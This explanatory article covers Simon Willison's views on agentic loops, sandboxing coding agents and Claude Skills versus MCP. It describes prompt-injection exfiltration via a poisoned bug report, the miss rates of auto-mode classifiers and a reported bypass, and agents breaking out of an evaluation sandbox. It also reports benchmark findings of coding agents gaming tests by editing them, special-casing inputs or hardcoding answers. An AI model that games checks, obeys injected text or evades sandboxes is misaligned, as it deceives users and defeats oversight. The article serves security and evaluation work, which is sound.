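# Simon Willison on agentic loops, Claude Skills and the risks of shell access

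## What is an agentic loop, and how does Simon Willison say to design one?

Simon Willison is a programmer and blogger who co-created Django, a Python framework for building websites, and wrote Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing databases. In *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), he recalled coining the term "prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in text an AI system will read. He published two related blog posts about AI agents in 2025. In "Designing agentic loops" (30 September), he argued that using a coding agent well means choosing its goal, tools and limits with care. In "Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP" (16 October), he argued that plain files of instructions may be a better way to extend an agent than a protocol for connecting tools. Both posts assume the agent can run commands on a computer.

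### From language model to agent

A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". Models process text as tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. A model's context window is the limit on how many tokens it can take in at once.

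A model cannot open a file or start a program without the software around it, which developers call the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model outputs a request to use one of them (a tool call), the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. For programming, the most powerful of these tools is the shell, which runs typed commands on a computer. An agent with shell access can do whatever those commands can do, including running any program operated by typed commands (a CLI tool), such as GitHub's gh.

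Willison had avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone he asked seemed to mean something different by it. He once collected 211 definitions on Twitter and had a model sort them into 13 groups. On 18 September 2025 he settled on one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Willison (2025) explains in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that "tools in a loop" means the harness runs a cycle of request, action and result, and "to achieve a goal" means the cycle has a stopping condition. He left out "set by a user" because one model can now set the goal for another. He also saw no need to add memory, since the earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory. He least likes the business definition of agents as replacements for staff, because software, unlike a person, can't take responsibility for a mistake.

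### Setting up the search

Coding agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex CLI write code, run it, read the errors and try again. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, calls them brute-force tools for finding solutions to coding problems. If a person can reduce a problem to a clear goal and a set of tools, an agent can often solve it by trial and error. Most of the human skill goes into setting up this search, especially into defining a goal with a check that the agent can run itself. For example, an agent told to "make this page faster" can do little without a command that prints the loading time.

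This kind of search is slow if a person must approve each command, so Willison prefers to let the agent run unattended, in what he calls YOLO mode, inside an environment that limits the damage it can do.

For tools, Willison usually prefers shell commands to MCP, Anthropic's standard for offering named tools to agents. Good models already know how to use many command-line programs, such as ffmpeg for video, and when a first attempt fails, the agent can usually correct it from the error message. For less familiar programs, he writes a short AGENTS.md, a text file of project notes that coding agents read. One of his projects needed screenshots of websites, so he installed shot-scraper, his own command-line tool, and put a single example command in the file, with a web address, a width of 800 pixels and an output filename. The agent could work out from that example how to take a screenshot of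 any other page.

An agent may not follow notes of this kind. In October 2026 Willison (2026) quoted the programmer Geoffrey Huntley on an agent that kept bypassing his diagnostics library. Huntley expected the agent to drift from a line in AGENTS.md, so he instead wrote a script that inspects each change before it enters the project's history, rejects any that bypass the library, and sends the agent a message to use it. He reported that compliance was then "ten out of ten". The script fits Willison's scheme well because it turns advice into another check inside the loop.

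Some tasks need a password or an access key. Willison advises giving the agent credentials for a test environment where possible, and putting a tight budget limit on any credential that can spend money. For example, one of his applications on Fly.io, a hosting company, shut down when idle and took too long to start up again. He realised that he could investigate much faster if Claude Code could edit the configuration files, deploy them and time the launches itself. Fly.io lets a customer create separate organisations, each with its own budget, and issue a key that can create or change applications only within one of them. Willison made an organisation for the investigation, set a $5 budget, issued the key and let the agent run. He says the results weren't useful enough to describe in more detail, but the project gave him the idea that designing such a loop is a skill of its own.

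### One loop, step by step

Another of his examples, a slow database query, shows the cycle more plainly. His version is brief: have the agent time the query, then add and drop indexes in an isolated development database and measure the effect. (An index is a sorted lookup structure that spares the database from reading every row.)

Suppose the query lists one customer's orders and takes four seconds, and the goal is under half a second. The agent first runs the query with a timer, and the harness returns the time. The agent then checks how the database runs the query and finds that it reads the whole orders table. It adds an index on the customer column and times the query again. If the time falls only to one second, the agent might try an index on customer and date together. If that makes no difference, it removes that index and tries something else. Each result stays in the conversation,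 so the next attempt can build on it, and the loop ends when the query takes less than half a second.

The timer alone is a poor check, though, because a query that returns only half of the orders may also be faster. A sensible design would also have the agent compare the rows the query returns before and after the change.

The following month, Willison (2025) wanted to run DeepSeek-OCR, a model that reads text out of images, on an NVIDIA Spark. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had just released the model, and the Spark's processor and graphics chip need particular versions of the supporting software. He had failed at this kind of installation before. On 20 October he started an isolated container on the machine, installed Claude Code in it and turned off the approval requests. In one long prompt, he told the agent where to find the code and the model, gave it a photographed newspaper article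 as the test image, and asked for running notes and reusable scripts.

After 13 minutes the agent stopped and reported that the graphics chip was too new for the installed version of PyTorch, the library the model runs on. Willison was fairly confident from earlier experiments that a suitable version existed, and he asked whether the agent had looked for one. It listed the versions on PyTorch's download site, found a newer one and got the model running. Then it reported success and directed him to an output file that contained only whitespace. He pointed this out, and the agent tried the alternative prompts in the model's documentation until it got clean text. In a third short message, he asked for a zip file of the results. The job took just under 40 minutes, and he was actively involved for five to ten of them.

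Willison counted this as a huge win, but admitted that he hadn't read all the notes the agent produced and that they might contain "all sorts of errors". His two interventions supplied what the loop lacked. The first drew on experience that would be hard to write down in advance. The second made up for a missing check, since a command that searched the output file for the article's headline would have caught the blank file without him.

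### Which problems suit a loop, and why tests matter

Willison looks for problems with clear success criteria where finding a good answer will probably take tedious trial and error. He recognizes them when he thinks "ugh, I'm going to have to try a lot of variations here". Besides the slow query, he names finding the cause of a failing test, upgrading the outside packages a project depends on, and shrinking an oversized Docker container (a bundle of a program with everything it needs to run).

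Automated tests, small programs that check whether other code works as it should, matter in all four cases. In debugging, the goal is to make a failing test pass. In the other three, tests check that the agent hasn't broken anything else while pursuing its goal. The quickest way to shrink a container is to delete something the program needs, and the agent will only find out from a test. An upgrade can install cleanly and still change how a feature behaves. Willison adds that agents are good at writing tests for projects that have none, though these tests would presumably reflect any misunderstanding the agent has of the project.

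By December Willison was putting more weight on test suites than on any other part of the method. In *2025*, his review of the year, Willison (2025) wrote that the newest agents were remarkably effective when he could give them an existing test suite, which he called "the big unlock". He calls these collections conformance suites. They work best when they don't depend on any one programming language, so that every new implementation can run against the same tests. With Codex CLI he moved JustHTML, a program that parses web pages, from Python to JavaScript by prompting alone. A comment under the forum post *building sqlite with a small swarm* credits that success to the roughly 9,200 cases in the html5lib test collection. He also had Claude Code rewrite a small JavaScript engine in Python, working from his phone. The borrowed tests gave him "some confidence" in the result, enough to run JavaScript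 he had written himself but not a stranger's. He advised anyone launching a new protocol or language in 2026 to publish a conformance suite with it, and on 30 January he released one of his own, *sqlite-ast-conformance 0.1* (2026), for programs that parse database queries.

### Passing the check without doing the job

The main objection to this approach is that an agent searches for whatever satisfies the check, which may not be what its user meant. Jacob Sansbury, whose company runs an online game that agents develop largely on their own, described a case that Willison quoted in October 2026. The company had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The model had secured the insecure features by switching them off, and had left a note to turn them back on once the fixes were done.

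*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents game their tests by giving them tasks that no honest solution can pass. It adapts problems from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic exercises) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test so that, for example, a function that should return 4 for a given input must return 5 to pass. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks. Any pass counts as cheating because the instructions tell agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong.

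OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that checked for the test's exact input, counted the test's calls to a function and changed the answer accordingly, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

These rates come from tasks that agents can't pass honestly, which are rarer in ordinary work than in the benchmark, though real projects do contain wrong tests. The experiments on loop design bear directly on Willison's advice. Letting agents see their failures and resubmit, which is the core of an agentic loop, raised the average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also hurt honest performance. Making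 the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still cheat in other ways. Some models cheated much less when they could flag a task for human attention and quit. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's barely changed.

Newer models still cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh reran some of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026 and found cheating rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5.

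The tasks in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) are all possible, which brings them closer to Willison's use of test suites. Agents had to follow written specifications to build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of each feature separately, but not a second set that used the same features in combination. The researchers measured gaming as the gap between the two pass rates. Agents running models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

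In the most blatant case, the agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of answers, which it had produced by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that scored 53% and 43%, but the automatic search discarded it because the table had a higher visible score. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and far more often the agent built each feature in isolation and the parts failed to work together. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. That doesn't seem like "gaming", but it still misleads a user who looks only at the test report.

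Better tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task rose by 25. They also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed every test in a respected conformance suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of the SpecBench hidden tests. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that the compiler accepted, because the suite had checked only valid ones.

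In mid-October 2026, Willison (2026) ran an experiment that produced far too much code for him to make up for a weak check by inspecting the result. He used a mode of Claude Code that writes a program to coordinate a network of agents. From his phone, he sent one sentence asking for a fast Rust extension that would add the SPARQL query language to the SQLite database engine. The sentence named no test suite. The agents ran for more than 12 hours, and his only other prompt, the next day, asked for documentation, a tutorial and example data. He appeared to have a full implementation, but he couldn't feasibly review all the code, and even following the documentation would have taken him serious work. He wrote that he wasn't sure what to do with it, or how valuable it could be if he couldn't, or wouldn't, put in the time to understand it.

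## What are the security costs of letting an agent run shell commands?

When Willison wrote about agentic loops, coding agents such as Claude Code by default asked the user to approve almost every command. Willison finds this tedious and thinks it makes the agents much worse at solving problems by trial and error. YOLO mode approves every action automatically. In his October 2025 talk, Willison said this makes Claude Code feel like a completely different product, and he suspects that many people who see little value in coding agents have never tried this mode. But in YOLO mode, an agent that makes a mistake or is misled can do anything its user could do by typing commands.

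In June 2026, Willison (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar in one of his applications, asked why it was there and walked away. He came back to find browser windows opening by themselves. The agent had written its own test pages, worked out how to take screenshots of the windows, edited the application to simulate a key press, and built a small web server to collect measurements. The fix was two lines long. Nothing malicious had happened, but he found it alarming to think how far the same agent could go on an attacker's instructions.

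Willison lists three risks of running an agent unattended:

- A bad command may delete or mangle things the user cares about.
- An attacker may steal files or data the agent can see, such as source code or access keys.
- An attacker may use the machine against someone else, either to flood a target with traffic or to hide where an intrusion comes from.

He also gives three ways to respond. The first is to run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. The second, his favourite, is to use someone else's computer, often through GitHub Codespaces, a service that provides a temporary machine in the browser. At worst, an attacker then steals the project's code or bad code reaches its repository. The third, which he says most people choose, is to take the risk, try to keep the agent away from malicious text and hope to catch any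 mistake in time.

He offered no figures for that remark, but later data from Anthropic partly support it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Some of those people may have been working inside a sandbox, so the share who took the risk without one is unknown.

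### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In a prompt injection attack, an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads. Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. The weakness is similar because a model receives its user's request and the contents of, say, a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it can mistake the page's text for the request. Willison's rule is to assume that anyone who can get text into an agent's context fully controls what it does next, including which tools it calls. That could be the author of a web page, a bug report, or a set of instructions the user has downloaded to give the agent a new skill.

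Willison coined another term, the lethal trifecta, for the three conditions that let such an attack steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Suppose an agent can read a company's private source code and connect to the internet, and a developer asks it to fix a problem described in a public bug report. If an attacker has added instructions to the report telling the agent to send them the code, the agent may do so.

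Removing any one of the three elements prevents this theft. The agent has nothing to steal without the private code, and the attacker can't reach the agent without the public report. Without the connection, the agent may still try to obey the attacker, but it can't send the code out. But this protects only against theft. An agent with no network access can still delete files, and one with no private data can still attack other machines.

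For coding agents, the connection is often the most practical element to remove, because the agent needs the code to do its work and most projects use packages and documentation written by strangers. Willison has an easier time than others because most of his code is already public.

### Why network limits are harder than file limits

Willison says limiting an agent's access to files is easy, but limiting its network access is "really hard". A user normally knows which folder the agent needs, and the sandbox can hide everything else. Network needs are harder to predict because the agent may have to fetch a package or manual from an address nobody anticipated. If an allowed address accepts data, the agent could also leak data to it.

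Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code has a "trusted" network setting meant for installing packages. Its default list of allowed addresses has dozens of entries, and in *Claude Code for web*, Willison said this made him nervous that one of them might offer a way to send data out. He thinks the user has nothing to worry about when network access is off. He also keeps a setting called "Everything", which allows all addresses, for projects with no secrets or private code. This is consistent with the trifecta, which requires access to private data.

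On a user's own Mac, Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, a program that controls which sites the agent can contact. Willison at first didn't trust the sandboxes built into coding agents because he hadn't seen convincing documentation. He was much happier after Anthropic published a detailed account of its methods in May 2026. Willison (2026) praised the account partly because Anthropic admitted in it to risks the company had missed, including a way for data to leave through its own service.

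Another defence is to keep secrets out of the sandbox. In February 2026 Willison described a hosted sandbox from Deno, a company that makes software for running JavaScript, which gives the code inside a placeholder instead of the real access key. When the code contacts an approved address, a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key, so the agent can use the key without ever receiving it. This complements his earlier advice to set budget limits, which reduce the harm a stolen key can do.

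### Code that leaves the sandbox

A sandbox protects the machine while the agent is working. In the Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk, the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that it doesn't protect whoever runs the agent's code afterwards. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, the program it writes may be malicious, and someone will probably run it with network access eventually. Stolen data could even leave the sandbox inside the code.

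Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, replied that developers already deal with this when they review contributions from strangers: "if you're not sure what the code does, you don't merge it." Green doubted that review could work at an agent's speed. He put Willison's output at about 7,000 lines a day and said nobody reviews well at that rate, especially when an attacker has tried to hide something.

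Willison answered that the three projects in his talk carried effectively no risk of this kind. He had thrown away the container from one, reviewed the code of another, and built the third to run inside the browser's sandbox. He said he is much more cautious with code that has real stakes. But when Green explained how data might leak through published code, both Willison and Ptacek accepted that the threat was real.

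Green's objection seems right, though how much it matters depends on where the code is used. It hardly affects a throwaway experiment but matters a great deal for a public website, which needs network access and usually handles other people's data. Keeping secrets away from the agent prevents the leak but not sabotage, against which the main defence is still review. That defence isn't available for projects like Willison's SPARQL extension, which he couldn't feasibly review.

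### Normalization of deviance

In his review of 2025, Willison admitted that he runs in YOLO mode all the time, although he is "deeply aware of the risks involved". He wrote that it hadn't harmed him yet, and that this was the problem. He was drawing on security researcher Johann Rehberger's essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The phrase comes from sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had known for years about the faulty seal that caused the disaster, but after enough successful launches NASA stopped taking the danger seriously.

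Rehberger argues that AI users are making the same mistake, and that the longer they get away with running insecure systems, the closer they come to a disaster of their own. A clean record is poor evidence of safety, because a hundred uneventful sessions may only mean that nobody attacked. But his argument doesn't establish that a disaster is near.

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within the year. The worst version he could imagine was a worm that used prompt injection to spread between developers' computers through the packages they publish. He conceded that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, "and every six months it doesn't happen." He also predicted, more hopefully, that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing". He thought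 the technology mostly existed but needed to become easier to use.

In June Willison named agents running outside a sandbox as the most likely cause of the disaster he predicted. In July OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made headlines but fits the prediction poorly. Willison was worried about developers who give agents unrestricted access to their own machines and attackers who mislead those agents, whereas the July agents were taking a test in a company's laboratory and no outsider had planted instructions for them. On 8 August he wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year", and he doesn't appear to have judged the prediction since.

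### Automatic screening

Anthropic has tried to make unattended agents safer by automating approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026.

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after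 50 or more prompts. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps.

He was less sure about prompt injection, which worries him more than accidents. Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario mostly measure how consistently a model handles it, so 72 is the more cautious sample size. If attacks succeed with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in 72 independent cases is (1 − p)^72, which falls to 5% when p is about 4%. The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to about one in 25. Treating all 720 runs as independent would lower that limit to 0.4%.

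Even the 4% figure applies only to attacks like those in the sample. The testers tuned their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, but a real attacker can tune against the current one. It is also hard to tell from the test how much the screening adds, because the newest models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks with auto mode switched off. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, designed attacks to find the classifier's weak points. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the miss rate to expect in normal use. Later in August, Rehberger reported an attack that he said got past auto mode about 80% of the time.

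Willison argued in his 2025 talk that using AI to detect prompt injection is worthless as a security defence, because it can't catch every attack. This is reasonable when an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses one attack in a hundred, and each attempt is independent, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. But requiring a filter to catch everything is too strict for accidents. An agent about to delete the wrong folder isn't trying to get past the filter, so blocking most such commands prevents most of the damage.

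Taken literally, the standard would also rule out sandboxes, since programs sometimes escape from them. Willison knows this and still considers a container a reasonable risk for most people. His preference makes more sense as a view about how much a defence depends on correct predictions. A classifier has to predict what a command will do, while a sandbox can apply a fixed rule even when the agent and the classifier are both wrong. This is why he favours what he calls deterministic sandboxes, outside the agent's own layer.

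Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Screening mainly reduces the likelihood, and a sandbox limits the damage if it holds. After the July breakout, Willison quoted Ptacek's opinion that it surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

### External sandboxes

In November 2026 Willison released his own sandbox design with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent stays outside the sandbox and sends every command to a Linux system inside. That system can access only the folders and network addresses the user has allowed. Willison particularly wanted a way to try smaller models that run on a user's own machine without worrying that a mistake or a prompt injection would lead them to do damage.

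One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running programs in isolation; the second uses Apple's container software; and the third uses QEMU, which simulates a whole computer. All three accept the same requests, so a user can switch between them. They work with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. An optional proxy enforces the list of allowed addresses, which the user can change while the sandbox is running. The proxy can also add access keys to outgoing requests without revealing them to the agent, much as Deno's does.

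The division makes sense because the harness has to hold the user's login and contact the model, while a test that the agent has just written usually needs to do neither. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers, describes a similar split and suggests keeping logins, billing and audit records in the harness, outside the sandbox. It says that putting the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes, but leaves the harness and the commands it runs within the same boundary.

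Some developers would rather put everything, including the harness, inside the sandbox. In a Hacker News discussion of *The agent harness belongs outside the sandbox*, an article posted by shad42, a commenter wrote that they barely trusted the harness more than the model. They argued that if the harness can do something the model can't, users should assume the model will find out how to make the harness do it. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox confines the commands sent to it, so this objection applies to whatever the harness can still do on the user's machine.

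The list of allowed network addresses also remains a weak point. O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, notes that real projects often depend on local databases and internal services. When the agent's tests fail because the sandbox can't reach them, a developer will be tempted to keep allowing more addresses until little isolation is left.

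## Why did Willison think Claude Skills might matter more than MCP?

An agent that can run commands can also open a file of instructions and follow it. Anthropic built Claude Skills on this ability and launched them on 16 October 2025. The same day, in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, Willison (2025) predicted that Skills would spread faster than MCP, the company's earlier standard for extending agents.

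### How MCP offers tools

Before MCP, connecting several AI applications to several services could require separate code for every pair, or up to M × N integrations for M applications and N tools (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). With MCP, each application and each service implements the same protocol once. The service's side of the connection is a program called an MCP server, which can run on the user's machine or elsewhere.

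Under the Model Context Protocol (2024) specification, the harness requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema for its arguments. A calendar server, for instance, might offer a tool that creates events and requires a title and a start time. When the model calls the tool, the harness passes the arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

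A model retains nothing between requests, so the harness resends the conversation each time, typically with all the tool definitions. The model then processes every definition at each step, including those for tools it never uses.

### How a Skill loads

A Skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md and, optionally, scripts and further documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that a Skill loads in stages. At the start of a session, the model receives only the name and a short description of each installed Skill. If a request seems to match one of them, the agent opens that Skill's SKILL.md. This file may point to others, which the agent opens only if it needs them.

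In Anthropic's PDF Skill, the instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so an agent that only has to extract text never needs to read them. The Skill also has a script that lists a form's fields. The agent can run it without reading the code or the PDF into its context window, because the script returns only the list.

Willison knew about this design before the launch. On 10 October, after a tip in a post by the programmer Jesse Vincent, he had Claude make a zip file of everything in its skills folder, then published the contents on GitHub. In *16 posts tagged “skills”*, he describes finding instructions for handling PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, along with dozens of Python scripts.

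On launch day Willison tried slack-gif-creator, a Skill for making animated GIFs for Slack. He asked for a GIF about how Skills are "way cooler than MCPs", and Claude wrote a Python script that used code from the Skill's folder. Slack GIFs can't exceed 2 MB, so the Skill includes a function that checks the file's size, and the model can try again if the file is too big. This is a small agentic loop in which the Skill supplies the check. The check covers only size, though, and Willison called the GIF "terrible".

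### The argument

Willison didn't set his argument out formally, but it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tool descriptions crowd the context window. GitHub's official MCP server used tens of thousands of tokens on its own, and a few more servers left little room for useful work.
2. An agent with a shell can do most of what MCP tools do. It can run a CLI tool instead, and ask the tool for its help text when it needs instructions.
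3. Text files are easy to write, share and move between vendors.
4. So Skills should spread faster than MCP. He expected a "Cambrian explosion" that would make the MCP rush of 2025 "look pedestrian by comparison".

Willison said Skills depend entirely on the model having files to read and a place to run commands, which he called their biggest difference from MCP. He saw their power as another reason to give models safe coding environments, but said developers still had to work out how to limit the damage from attacks such as prompt injection to an acceptable level.

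His most ambitious example was a folder of Skills for data journalism. One would explain where to find US census data and how it is structured. Others would cover loading data into a database, publishing it online and drawing clear charts. An experienced reporter would write one on finding stories in new data. Willison said this would be a "data journalism agent" made of Markdown files and perhaps a couple of scripts. The reporter's advice is the best example of why Skills are useful, because it would be very hard to express as a tool with a fixed list of arguments.

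Willison said Skills excited him because they were simple. He was replying to people who objected that they were too simple to count as a feature, since developers already wrote instructions in Markdown and told their agents to read them. For example, a line in AGENTS.md could send an agent to a file about PDFs. The MCP specification covers hosts, clients, servers, several kinds of message and three ways of sending them, whereas a Skill leaves the hard parts to the harness and the computer it runs on.

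The objectors have a point about novelty, but it is weak evidence against Willison's prediction. Anthropic mostly added a convention, which can spread widely without being technically impressive. The harness finds the descriptions by itself, so a user can add a folder that someone else wrote without also editing AGENTS.md.

### How much space do tool descriptions take?

Some invented but plausible numbers show the scale of the token problem. Suppose an agent has 30 Skills, each with a 40-token description, and a job takes 20 requests to the model. The descriptions add 1,200 tokens to each request, or 24,000 over the job. A 30,000-token catalogue of MCP tools, sent with every request, adds 600,000.

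That 25-fold difference leaves out the tokens used by the Skill the agent opens. Anthropic's documentation lists about 100 tokens for each description and under 5,000 for a SKILL.md. On those figures, the descriptions would use 60,000 tokens over the job, and one long SKILL.md that stayed in the conversation throughout would add up to 100,000. The MCP catalogue would still use nearly four times as many tokens as the Skills.

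Caching may make the 600,000 tokens cost far less than their number suggests. When a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the model's provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that part. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification notes that listing tools in a consistent order makes this reuse more likely. But caching doesn't free any space in the context window. In a window of 200,000 tokens, the catalogue takes up 15% even when cached, while the 40-token descriptions take up 0.6%.

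Anthropic's own measurements support Willison on the size of these catalogues. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that the definitions of GitHub's 35 tools take up about 26,000 tokens. A set-up with GitHub, Slack and three monitoring services used about 55,000 tokens before the conversation began, and Anthropic had seen tool definitions take up 134,000.

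Long lists of tools also led models to choose the wrong ones. When Claude Opus 4 could search for tools instead of receiving every definition, its accuracy on Anthropic's MCP tests rose from 49% to 74%. The newer Opus 4.5, which had less room to improve, rose from 79.5% to 88.1%.

These drawbacks come from sending every definition at the start, which MCP doesn't require. The 2024 specification lets applications present tools however they choose. Willison's first premise was therefore true of how most applications used MCP in October 2025, but the problem wasn't inherent to the protocol.

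### Anthropic's answer to the token problem

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, published less than three weeks after Willison's post, proposed turning each MCP tool into a small code file on disk. The agent looks through the folders, opens the files for the tools it needs, and writes a program that calls them.

Anthropic gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a system for customer records. Normally the model receives the transcript from one tool call and then writes it all out again for the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model might make copying mistakes. In the proposed design, the program passes the transcript straight from one tool to the other without the model having to read it.

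In Anthropic's example, opening only the necessary files cut token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. The example was favourable because the agent started with a huge set of definitions and needed very few. Later that month, Anthropic released a related feature that lets Claude call tools from code and keeps the intermediate results out of its context window. On complex research tasks, average token use fell by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The two figures measure different savings, but the 37% reduction is probably a better guide to what a user would notice on a long job.

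Willison (2025) thought the proposal looked "very solid" and dealt with some of MCP's major drawbacks. His one complaint was that Anthropic had described the idea in detail without supplying code to run it. He also repeated that he no longer used MCP with coding agents.

The proposal does make MCP more like Skills, but it also gives MCP their main dependency, an environment where the model can run code. Anthropic acknowledged that this environment must be secure when an agent writes the code, which adds overhead that ordinary tool calls avoid. Searching for tools requires less, because the model can look up a definition without a shell. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for developers building agents, says this is now on by default, with some exceptions. In products that work this way, the first premise is much weaker.

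### Know-how and connections

The claim that a shell can replace most MCP tools faces a different objection. david.coffee's *I Still Prefer MCP Over Skills* proposes thinking of Skills as manuals and MCP servers as connectors. The author has an interest in the outcome, because he sells a service that makes MCP servers available remotely, but the distinction is useful. A Skill can teach an agent how a company writes its reports, but to open the company's calendar, the agent also needs a program that contacts the calendar service and a way to log in.

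A Skill for Google Calendar might require the agent to install a command-line program and manage its access keys. If Google ran an MCP server instead, the server could handle the login, work with phones as well as laptops, and gain new features without users having to reinstall anything.

Willison could answer that a CLI tool also provides a connection, and that developers often already have the right one installed and logged in. This works well for a programmer with GitHub's gh on their laptop, but less well for someone who has never opened a terminal and wants an assistant to move a meeting.

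Keeping the login away from the agent also improves security. In June 2026 Willison quoted Sean Lynch, a Hacker News commenter, who thought MCP's real advantage over Skills and CLI tools was that it could keep the login process out of the agent's context window. A proxy like Deno's can similarly protect a CLI tool's access key, but somebody has to set it up.

The same article goes too far in saying that many applications, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the standard web version of Claude, can't run CLI tools at all. Willison made his Slack GIF in Claude's mobile web app, which ran the Python for him. But an application that can run Python doesn't necessarily let an agent install any program, reach any service and stay logged in until the next session. Where an application doesn't allow this, Willison's argument doesn't apply, by his own condition.

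He also wrote that with Skills he no longer had to build a CLI tool, because he could describe the task in a Markdown file. How well that works probably depends on the model. In January 2026 he quoted Jeremy Daer of the software company 37signals, who said that cheap, fast models could reliably use a service through a CLI tool. Daer said only expensive models could use the service's raw programming interface, and they used a lot of tokens working out what to do. Replacing a good CLI tool with a written description may therefore use up some of the tokens the Skill was meant to save.

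Skills and MCP can be used together. Anthropic said at the launch that it would explore Skills that teach agents to work with MCP servers, and david.coffee's author already uses such Skills. When a server requires dates in an unexpected format, the author asks Claude to record this in a Skill so that Claude doesn't have to rediscover it in the next session.

### Moving Skills between products

Willison's third premise looks strongest where a Skill is plain prose. On launch day, he pointed out that a user could give Anthropic's PDF folder to OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI and tell it to read SKILL.md. Neither tool had built-in support for Skills, but both could read a file and run a script.

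A Skill's settings are less portable. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025, with an optional field listing the tools a Skill may use. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code uses this field to decide what to allow, but Anthropic's software kit for building agents doesn't read it. A restriction that works in Claude Code can therefore have no effect in an agent built with the kit. Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny", but also "quite heavily under-specified".

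### Skills from strangers

Easy sharing also carries risks. A Skill contains instructions for the agent to follow, often with code for it to run, and strangers can publish Skills in public registries. Anthropic recommends installing Skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others first.

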